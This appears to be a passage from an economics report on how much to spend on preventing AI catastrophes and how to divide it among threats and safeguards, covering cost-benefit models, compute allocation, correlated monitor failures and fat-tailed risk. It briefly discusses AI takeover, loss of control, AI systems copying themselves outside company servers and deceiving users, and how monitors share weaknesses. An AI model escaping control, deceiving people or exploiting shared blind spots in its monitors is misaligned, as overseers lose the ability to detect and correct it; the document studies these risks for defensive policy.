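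The reply is weaker for foundations, which give catastrophe a large share of their AI safety money. The best evidence that fear isn't the only reason comes from superforecasters, most of whom don't work on AI. Their median answer gives the 400,000 deaths a year at the low end of the table's range. That estimate would have to be three times too high for the true figure to fall within the range for biological attack, and more than 300 times too high for it to fall below that range. An error that large is possible, and even if the superforecasters are right about the danger, a grant to reduce it may achieve nothing. The evidence supports taking loss of control seriously, but it can't show that foundations have given it the right share.

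### Records that would separate the explanations

The random samples of projects that Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish would allow a much better test. Suppose a company published 30 projects every two weeks, and the share that dealt with young users rose from 10 to 20 percent after a lawsuit. Seven samples before the lawsuit and seven after, or about three months on each side, would give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if the draws were independent. Comparing the company with its rivals would help explain the change. If rivals that had not been sued made the same shift during the same news coverage, the likely cause would be publicity or fear of future lawsuits. If only the sued company shifted, its own legal risk would be a better explanation.

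Governments could supply their half of the evidence more easily. The UK institute could publish what it spent on each threat in the years before and after February 2025, which would show whether it shifted money between threats when it changed its name.

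## How much to spend in total, and who should pay

A league table can't show how much to spend in total on preventing AI catastrophes, so economists use cost-benefit analysis. Several conclude that society should spend far more than it does. They may well be right, but their models rely on guesses about what safety spending achieves, and some of the best-known results depend on questionable settings.

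### Jones's spending rule

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

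What people would pay to remove a risk isn't yet a budget, because money may not reduce the risk much. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar does no more good there than it would as consumption. That gives a rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

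Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of the average American's consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which Jones considers low, the rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

Effectiveness should fall as spending rises, so the full model uses a curve:

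remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × e^(−k × spending)

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives results ranging from 5.9 percent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

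In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones said $100 billion was easy to justify.

However, the baseline recommendation fails the cost-benefit test that motivates it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person but lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to mix units, because it measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income. This makes a life count for about ten times as much as Jones intends. In consistent units, even the first dollar of safety spending yields only about 40 cents of benefit, so the baseline recommendation should be zero.

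Assuming a larger risk would restore much of the original conclusion. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent. If all of that risk fell within the next ten years, recommended spending under the corrected model would be about 8 percent of GDP a year.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead. Growiec and Prettner also ask whether it should, by working out how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In one future, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by 30 percent a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at once. The largest risk the planner would accept is:

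acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare if people stay in charge ÷ welfare after a safe takeover)

If a safe takeover made the future twice as good, for example, the planner would accept a 50 percent risk.

Welfare is the sum of each year's utility, discounted at 3 percent a year. Utility depends on consumption, C, and on a number, θ, that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

utility = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

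When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed, so people near the ceiling gain almost nothing from growth but still lose everything if they die. At exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling, and the planner accepts a 45 percent risk. At 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner think realistic, the planner accepts only 0.28 percent, and at 2 only about 0.001 percent.

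How close people are to the ceiling depends on a less visible assumption, the starting level of consumption. The published results match a level about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* gives a more usual American value of about $250,000 per year of life, or six years of consumption. Lowering the starting level to match that value raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. This falls within the range of roughly 10 to 25 percent that leaders of AI companies have given for the probability of doom, so the planner might or might not go ahead.

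Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the figure is 25 percent. These results are more believable than the 0.28 percent because they use the version without a ceiling, which values a year of life at about 11 years of consumption, less than twice the usual value. But the payment buys complete safety, which no real programme offers, so it is the most the planner would pay, not a recommended budget.

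### The case without distant generations

Some arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments can't use this argument, because many voters don't accept that it would be a terrible loss if future people never existed, and because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in risk. They show that an ordinary cost-benefit test already supports much more spending, even if it counts only Americans.

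Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four fifths of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

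These assumptions are cautious, except for the 0.1 points, which is a judgment about what the measures would achieve. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

Pandemic prevention is better supported by evidence than the rest of the package. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is enough to justify the cost of the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

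There is no such record for AI, but the AI measures account for at most $10 billion of the total cost. On the cautious assumptions, they would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Safety work costing $10 billion could plausibly do that, though nobody has shown it.

### What a dollar of safety spending achieves

None of these models measures how spending reduces risk. Jones chooses a curve for this relationship. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to agree that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 imagined versions of the coming decade. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by assuming that the planner can buy complete safety.

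The assumptions differ widely. The table converts them to a common price and adds Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate for AGI safety research.

| Estimate | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jones, first dollars in the baseline | About $890 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $40 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | $8 billion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | $20 million to $12.5 billion |

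The rows don't describe exactly the same risk, since Shulman and Thornley include nuclear war and pandemics, but that can't explain a gap of more than 40,000-fold. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $340 billion to Americans. Jones's price is well above that and all the others are far below it, so whether any spending is justified depends on which row is used.

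Jones's price is so high because it comes from a single smooth curve that covers every level of spending, from the first dollar to a whole year's GDP. If the field's best opportunities are cheap, the first few billion dollars could achieve much more than the curve predicts. Returns could also fall faster than it predicts. Spending $100 billion a year would give the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field about $90 million each. Most of the money would have to go to computing power or to people who don't yet work in the field, and no study has tested what that spending would achieve.

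The next table shows how Jones's recommendation changes with effectiveness.

| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Recommended spending, published model, 1% risk | Recommended spending, consistent units, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 8.8% of GDP |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

If effectiveness falls tenfold, from 50 to 5 percent, both columns fall to zero. Jones's quick check for this is to multiply three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. The best budget is zero if the product is below 1. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, but cutting effectiveness to 5 percent gives 0.3. His simulations draw effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99 percent, so it is 5 percent or lower in only about one draw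 in 20.

Shulman and Thornley's cautious case also fails if the package is a tenth as effective, because the benefit falls to about $65 billion while the cost stays at $400 billion. In their preferred case, the benefit would still be about twice the cost. The argument for spending more than today is therefore fairly strong if the next few billion dollars would buy useful work. Justifying a total in the hundreds of billions would require much better evidence about what the money would achieve.

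### Why nobody volunteers to pay

The typical person in Jones's model pays for safety and gets all the benefit, but no real company or government is in that position. If one AI company makes extinction less likely, almost all the people it protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Jones described the result to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company thinks the others will race ahead whatever it does, so if it slowed down, it would lose business without making the world much safer.

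Countries have a similar problem. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, while a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. She compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten the whole planet. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent roughly $3 billion on asteroid defence, and she guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating impact. Those figures imply that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones's method would use. Europe has spent even less per person, and most other countries have spent almost nothing.

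Chevalier's calculation depends heavily on her guess about the halved risk, but the low spending is still informative because asteroid defence is popular and the technology works. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it. AI safety is a harder case because the public can't easily tell whether the money is achieving anything, and a country that holds back AI development also gives up economic benefits that its rivals can take.

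Sharing the cost among countries would make more measures worth funding. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it gained, but it would be worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill.

Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research, which would make the companies that create the risk pay to reduce it. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, a 10 percent tax on all its computing costs would raise about $4 billion a year. Raising $100 billion with a 10 percent tax would require about $1 trillion of taxable spending. The tax would also slow AI development by making it more expensive. Lashkari asks whether anyone can separate safety spending from the pace of development,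 since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Safety work inside a company uses computing power that could go to other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among research to make AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. A regulator that wants more safety research has to decide whether the extra compute should come from capability research or from serving customers.

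The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At the start, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Every month carries a risk that people permanently lose control of AI, and the risk grows as AI becomes more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk in all later months. The regulator can't delay any stage of progress by more than a year, or deprive customers of more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months.

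Taking compute from capability research slows AI development, while taking it from customers does not change the pace. Slower development gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the danger at each stage. With Gan's settings, the extra time outweighs the prolonged danger, so compute taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers.

Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better AI and for the compute that becomes free once development ends. Which source takes less service from customers therefore depends on how much of the freed compute they could use. The table compares the reduction in danger per unit of service that customers lose.

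| Customers' share of compute after development ends | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Research |

Taking compute from customers does as much harm as taking it from research when customers would get 63.5 percent of the compute. A regulator willing to take more from customers should also start taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

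The answer also changes once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a company's compute. Above that share, taking compute for safety from research costs less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that cutting research would free. Gan cites accounts in which at least 73 percent of one leading company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from research there. Some of that 73 percent may have gone to safety work or other internal uses, so capability research's share could still be below the threshold.

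When customers pay, the regulator should take more of their compute early on. Early safety knowledge protects every later month, while customers get more out of each unit of compute as AI improves. With this timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Starting from 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Although the first drop looks much larger, both come from roughly halving the total danger, H, in the formula:

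probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

In the first case H falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and in the second from 0.29 to 0.15.

Gan presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The starting probability of 75 percent and the effectiveness of safety research both come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the effectiveness so that a one-year pause at the beginning would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, taking compute from capability research reduces the danger less than taking it from customers does, because slower progress then mostly prolongs the danger. Gan's advice about where to take compute from therefore depends as much on the effectiveness of safety research as Jones's advice about how much to spend in total.

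Gan tested rules that fix each share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. These rules did nearly as well as the best fixed shares chosen with that knowledge, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. A law could therefore simply set a fixed minimum share of compute for safety research without losing much, provided that regulators can tell safety research from capability research.

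### Dividing the total between threats

A case for spending more doesn't establish which threats should get the money. Jones's 1 percent risk combines lethal viruses that people design with AI and AI systems that escape human control, and the best total in his model would be the same whichever threat was more likely. Gan counts only loss of control, so in that model the extra safety compute doesn't reduce the risk of biological attack or everyday harm to users.

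Nearly $300 billion of Shulman and Thornley's package goes to biological threats, and at most $10 billion each to nuclear war and AI. Yet in the risk estimates they use, from the philosopher Toby Ord, AI accounts for more than half of the danger over the next century. The split could still be right if AI safety research can't use more than $10 billion well, but the cost-benefit test applies only to the package as a whole. The package would pass even if the AI money achieved nothing, as long as the pandemic measures delivered the entire 0.1-point reduction.

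## Why threats and measures cannot be ranked one by one

A league table lists each measure's cost-effectiveness ratio separately, so it would reveal a useless measure inside a package like Shulman and Thornley's. But the ranking is valid only if each ratio stays the same whatever else people fund, which isn't true for large catastrophes or for many safeguards.

### Disasters worth averting alone but not together

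Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask which of several possible disasters a society should pay to prevent. They measure the benefit of averting a disaster by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert it. They express the cost in the same unit, as a permanent tax on consumption.

In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. People who face both would give up 40 percent of their consumption to avert one, and averting one costs 35 percent, so each disaster passes a cost-benefit test. But once people avert the first, the second would cut consumption from 100 to 50 instead of from 50 to 25. Losing half hurts less when people start out richer, so they would now pay only 33 percent to avert the second disaster, which is less than the 35 percent it costs.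 Averting exactly one is therefore best, though averting both is still better than averting neither.

For disasters that strike at random and can recur, Martin and Pindyck derive a rule for choosing the best set:

score of a set = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ (product of (1 + cost) for every disaster in the set)

These benefits and costs are changes in welfare. If w is willingness to pay and τ is the tax, the benefit is (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and the cost is (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1. The number η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as θ does in Growiec and Prettner's model. When several disasters are averted, their benefits add but their costs multiply, so each disaster averted makes it harder to justify averting the next.

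In another example, η is 2 and there are three disasters. People would pay 50 percent of consumption to avert disaster A, and averting it would cost a third of consumption. They would pay 37.5 percent to avert either B or C, and averting each would cost 20 percent.

| Disasters averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| A | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| A and B | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
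| A, B and C | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| B and C | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 | 1.41 |

A government that started with the best single choice and added disasters to its set as long as the score rose would stop at A and B. It would miss the best set, which leaves out A.

Martin and Pindyck also try the rule on seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative. Averting each costs between 1 and 4 percent of consumption. With η at 2, the best set leaves out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it includes the climate catastrophe but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, although each would be worth averting if considered alone. Choosing the wrong set does fairly little damage here, though. With η at 2, averting the best five is worth about as much as a permanent 29 percent rise in consumption, compared with about 27 percent for averting all seven.

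The effect is also tiny at the scale of today's AI safety budgets. If people would pay 1 percent of consumption for the first measure, the second is worth adding as long as its benefit exceeds its cost by about 1 percent. A foundation dividing $400 million can ignore the effect, but it matters to a government considering Jones's 8 percent of GDP.

Extinction risks interact in the opposite direction. People can survive Martin and Pindyck's disasters, but humanity must survive every extinction risk to have a future, so the chances of survival multiply. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two risks, one with a 4 percent chance of survival and the other with a 40 percent chance. Raising the first chance to 9 percent gives an overall chance of 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent), while raising the second to 80 percent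 gives only 3.2 percent.

Reducing one extinction risk makes work on the others more valuable, but the effect is much smaller when the risks are small. Removing a 5 percent risk of extinction from AI would make work on any other extinction risk about 5 percent more valuable. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, however, extra safety compute raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 49 percent. If that catastrophe is as final as extinction, work on every other extinction risk becomes nearly twice as valuable.

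Intuition is a poor guide to these problems. Elga and his colleagues asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three extinction risks. On average, people spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

### Safeguards that fail together

Overlap between measures matters even when budgets are small. Suppose 100 attacks would succeed without protection, and each of two safeguards stops half of the attacks that reach it. If their failures are independent, the first safeguard stops 50 attacks and the second stops 25 of the remaining 50. If each costs $10 million, the first costs $200,000 per attack stopped and the second costs $400,000. A ranking that assessed each safeguard on its own would list both at $200,000.

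Now suppose that 40 of the 100 attacks use a trick that beats both safeguards. Each safeguard still stops half of all attacks, because it catches 50 of the other 60. Together they let through the 40 attacks that use the trick and between one and two others. The second safeguard now stops only about eight more attacks, at $1.2 million each. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot reduce the number of successful attacks below 40. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI guardrails, derives this limit formally and recommends safeguards with different suppliers and training data.

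The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the layers fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one in ten cases if they always failed together. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many share the same weaknesses. For example, several may stop working if AI abilities jump suddenly, and companies may skip any that make their products much worse.

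They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a company's present safeguard misses 10 attacks in 100. If the company adds a new one that misses only 5, but the first safeguard misses the same 5, then 5 attacks still get through. If it instead adds a cruder one that misses 30 in 100, independently of the first, only 3 would get through both on average.

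AI models that check other AI models may well share their weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

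None of these studies tested safeguards, but one result from the legal study is encouraging for them. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A company could block an answer whenever any one of several monitors flags it. This would catch more attacks than a vote among the monitors, but it would also refuse more harmless requests.

Safeguards can also fail together because their designers made the same mistake. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released helium much faster than an earlier risk analysis had assumed in its worst case. Any protection designed for that worst case would have been inadequate.

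Overlap between treatments has been measured well in medicine. *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation* (Dakin and Gray, 2018) compares statins, which lower cholesterol, with drugs that lower blood pressure. Used alone, a statin costs £13,541 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted for health), and a blood-pressure drug costs £16,119. Both are below a limit of £20,000, so a health service that judged them separately would pay for both. But each drug prevents a percentage of heart attacks and strokes, so a patient already on a statin has fewer for the blood-pressure drug to prevent. Adding the blood-pressure drug to the statin costs £54,760 per quality-adjusted life-year.

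### Tests that nobody acts on

Some measures are worth more together than apart. Dakin and Gray point out that testing whether a drug suits a patient does no good if the patient won't get the drug whatever the result. The same is true of testing AI models if nobody acts on the results, and of finding software flaws if nobody repairs them.

Suppose loss of control kills an expected 1,000 people a year, and blocking the release of every model that fails a safety test would prevent 400 of those deaths. A testing programme that costs $20 million prevents none of them if companies release the failed models anyway. A regulator that costs $20 million and can block releases also prevents none if it can't tell which models are dangerous. Together they prevent 400 deaths for $40 million, or $100,000 per death prevented.

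A league table cannot show this well. Assessed on their own, both measures would come last. If the regulator already exists, testing appears to save all 400 lives for $20 million, and if testing already exists, the regulator appears to do the same. In practice, a test usually achieves something by itself, because a company may fix a problem once it knows about it. The test's value depends on how often that happens.

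### One measure, several threats

Good information security keeps thieves from stealing a model. A thief could run a stolen model without its filters, so preventing theft guards against cyberattacks and biological attacks. Good security can also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers, which reduces the risk of loss of control.

If each threat has its own budget, a measure that reduces several threats can be rejected by every team even when its total benefit justifies the cost. Suppose better security costs $20 million a year and prevents 200 deaths from misuse and 100 from loss of control. A misuse team would pay $100,000 per life saved and a loss-of-control team $200,000. If neither team will pay more than $80,000 per life, both will reject the measure, although it costs only about $67,000 per life when deaths from both threats are counted.

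Martin and Pindyck's framework treats two disasters with a common remedy as one. By their figures, with η at 2, people would pay 8.6 percent of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism, 4.7 percent to avert bioterrorism, and about 12.6 percent to avert both. A measure that cost 10 percent would therefore be worth its cost if it prevented both threats, but not if it prevented only one.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) chose sets of policies to address three kinds of harm at once. Only 10 of the 62 policies were listed for more than one harm, but those 10 came up often in the chosen sets. The most common was having news publishers fact-check every story, which was expensive and the only policy listed for all three harms. These results come from simulated scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how the policies would work in practice.

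Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, could also help with several threats. Researchers look for patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty or power. If they find reliable ones, they might detect an AI system that is deceiving its users. They can also train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce dangerous output, which helps against misuse. The linear probe in Anthropic's latest weapons filters also helps against misuse. A funder who counted only the benefit for loss of control would undervalue this work. However, Dung and Mai warn that such methods could fail if dangerous behaviour doesn't correspond to stable patterns inside the model, and a company that relied on them against every threat could then lose several protections at once.

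A measure can also lower one risk while raising another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques probably make AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse more likely. A would-be dictator could use an obedient AI system to seize power, but can't rely on one that pursues its own goals.

If an alignment technique prevents 100 expected deaths from loss of control and causes 30 through misuse, its net benefit is 70 lives, and its cost per life saved is 43 percent higher than if only loss of control were counted. Filters or laws that stopped half of the added misuse would raise the net benefit to 85. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict between preventing loss of control and preventing misuse is unavoidable, and they recommend better governance and methods for controlling AI systems whose goals people can't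 trust. Their argument concerns future systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, so nobody can yet measure how much harm alignment would prevent or cause.

### Choosing measures inside a company

Safety measures inside an AI company often reduce speed or quality as well as costing money. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simple rule for choosing among them: a developer willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness chooses the measures that add the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. One way to measure the loss is by how much a safeguard slows the company's progress.

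Suppose a company will accept a 7 percent slowdown. A monitor would slow it by 2 percent and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Human review would slow it by 5 percent and lower the chance by 2 points, and stricter limits on what AI agents may do would slow it by 7 percent and lower the chance by 2.5 points. If the effects add up, the company should choose the monitor and human review, which together lower the chance by 3 points. But if the monitor and the reviewers miss the same things, the stricter limits may be the better choice. Safety would improve further if researchers found ways to reduce the slowdown from each measure or the company accepted a larger one.

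Redwood Research thinks the rule fits a company that shares the chooser's concerns but has to keep up with rivals, or one that lets safety-minded staff choose how to use a fixed allowance. It fits badly when a company acts to satisfy regulators, outside assessors or the public, because the company will then favour whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost.

### Comparing portfolios

The practical alternative to a league table is to compare portfolios, which are sets of measures that a funder could pay for together. The World Health Organization's CHOICE programme does something close to this for medicine. *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* explains that the programme's analysts evaluate each treatment alone and then in combinations. They start with the most cost-effective treatment and work out the best package at each step, multiplying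 the effects of treatments that act on the same rate of disease. *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* warns that adding treatments one at a time to an existing package may not make the best use of the money.

In an example that combines the hypothetical measures above, misuse and loss of control each kill an expected 1,000 people a year, and a funder has $60 million for three measures at $20 million each. The options are better security, testing, a regulator, and two misuse filters that each stop half of attacks but share a weakness. The measures' effects multiply, except those of the two filters with each other.

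| Portfolio | Misuse deaths averted | Loss-of-control deaths averted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, testing and regulator | 200 | 460 | 660 |
| One filter, security and testing | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Both filters and security | 667 | 100 | 767 |
| One filter, testing and regulator | 500 | 400 | 900 |

A ranking of individual measures would put the two filters and security at the top, with 500, 500 and 300 deaths averted. Together these three avert 767 deaths, fewer than the 1,300 obtained by adding their separate figures. The best portfolio includes the two measures that avert no deaths on their own, and it remains the best as long as the regulator acts on at least two thirds of failed tests.

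Five measures can form only ten sets of three, but 20 measures can form more than a million portfolios of any size. Martin and Pindyck shorten the search by dropping any project that costs more than people would pay for it alone. This works for separate disasters, but here it would drop both testing and the regulator.

Dakin and Gray suggest more useful shortcuts. Analysts can ignore interactions that are too small to change the decision, and assess measures together only when they are closely related. They can also work backwards, choosing the best treatment for a disease before deciding how much screening for it is worth. For AI, that would mean deciding what to do with a model that fails a test before setting the budget for testing.

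The best evidence on interactions comes from trials that compare groups given neither treatment, each one alone, and both together. An AI company could test two filters the same way. If each filter alone lets through 10 percent of attacks and they fail independently, both together would let through 1 percent. If both together let through 8 percent, the second filter adds very little. Where no such test exists, Dakin and Gray recommend using the most plausible guess about the interaction, because leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

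## When rare catastrophes dominate the average

Comparing portfolios still requires an estimate of the expected harm from each threat. For some threats, most of that harm comes from disasters so rare that nobody has recorded one. The estimate then depends on a guess about the worst cases, and under some standard assumptions in economics, the expected harm is infinite.

### How a small error changes the average

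Statisticians often model a fat tail with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the probability of a loss larger than x is x^(−a). The number a is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent makes huge losses more common. The average loss is:

mean = a ÷ (a − 1)

| Tail exponent | Average loss | Median loss | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 in 32,000 |
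| 1.1 | 11 | 1.9 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 1.9 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2.0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average loss is infinite for any tail exponent below 1. The median barely changes with the exponent, so two analysts can agree about ordinary losses and still disagree sevenfold about the average.

A small error in the exponent can reverse the ranking of two programmes. Suppose two threats strike equally often, and two equally expensive programmes each prevent a tenth of the losses from one of them. The first threat has a well-measured average loss of 15, so its programme prevents 1.5 per strike. The second has an estimated exponent of 1.1, which implies an average loss of 11, so its programme prevents 1.1 and ranks lower. If the exponent is really 1.05, the average loss is 21, and the second programme prevents 2.1 and ranks higher. An analyst would need roughly 2,000 recorded losses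 to tell these two exponents apart. With 100 losses and a true exponent of 1.1, the 95 percent interval would typically run from about 0.9 to 1.3, which is consistent with any average from about 4 to infinity.

The average of past losses also usually understates the true average. With an exponent of 1.1, half of the true average comes from losses above 1,000. A list of 100 losses has a 5 percent chance of including one that large, and lists without one average about 5.5, compared with a true average of 11. A list that includes one overstates the true average, because that single loss adds at least 10 to the list's average.

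The expected number of deaths among people alive today can't be infinite, because no disaster can kill more than about 8 billion of them. But economists can still get an infinite expected loss when they measure how much people value what they would lose.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under this theorem, people who don't know the scale of a risk may place an unlimited value on protection against it.

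1. Future consumption is uncertain. An analyst knows the average of its logarithm but not the spread, s.
2. The analyst estimates s from past observations. No finite number of them can rule out a very large s.
3. Averaging over every possible s fattens the tail. If the logarithm would follow a normal bell curve for a known s, it follows a Student-t distribution when s is unknown, and extreme falls become much more likely.
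4. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With the utility function that Growiec and Prettner used, its value is C^(−θ), where C is consumption as a share of today's. If θ is 2, a fall to a tenth of today's consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much, and a fall to a hundredth makes it worth 10,000 times as much.
5. Far enough into the tail, this value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

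For example, suppose the probability of a drop in consumption falls 16-fold each time the logarithm of the drop doubles. Going from a tenth of today's consumption to a hundredth doubles the logarithm, so the probability falls 16-fold, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises 100-fold. Going from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth doubles the logarithm again, so the probability falls another 16-fold, but the value rises 10,000-fold. More observations make the probability fall faster, but for large enough drops the value always rises faster still.

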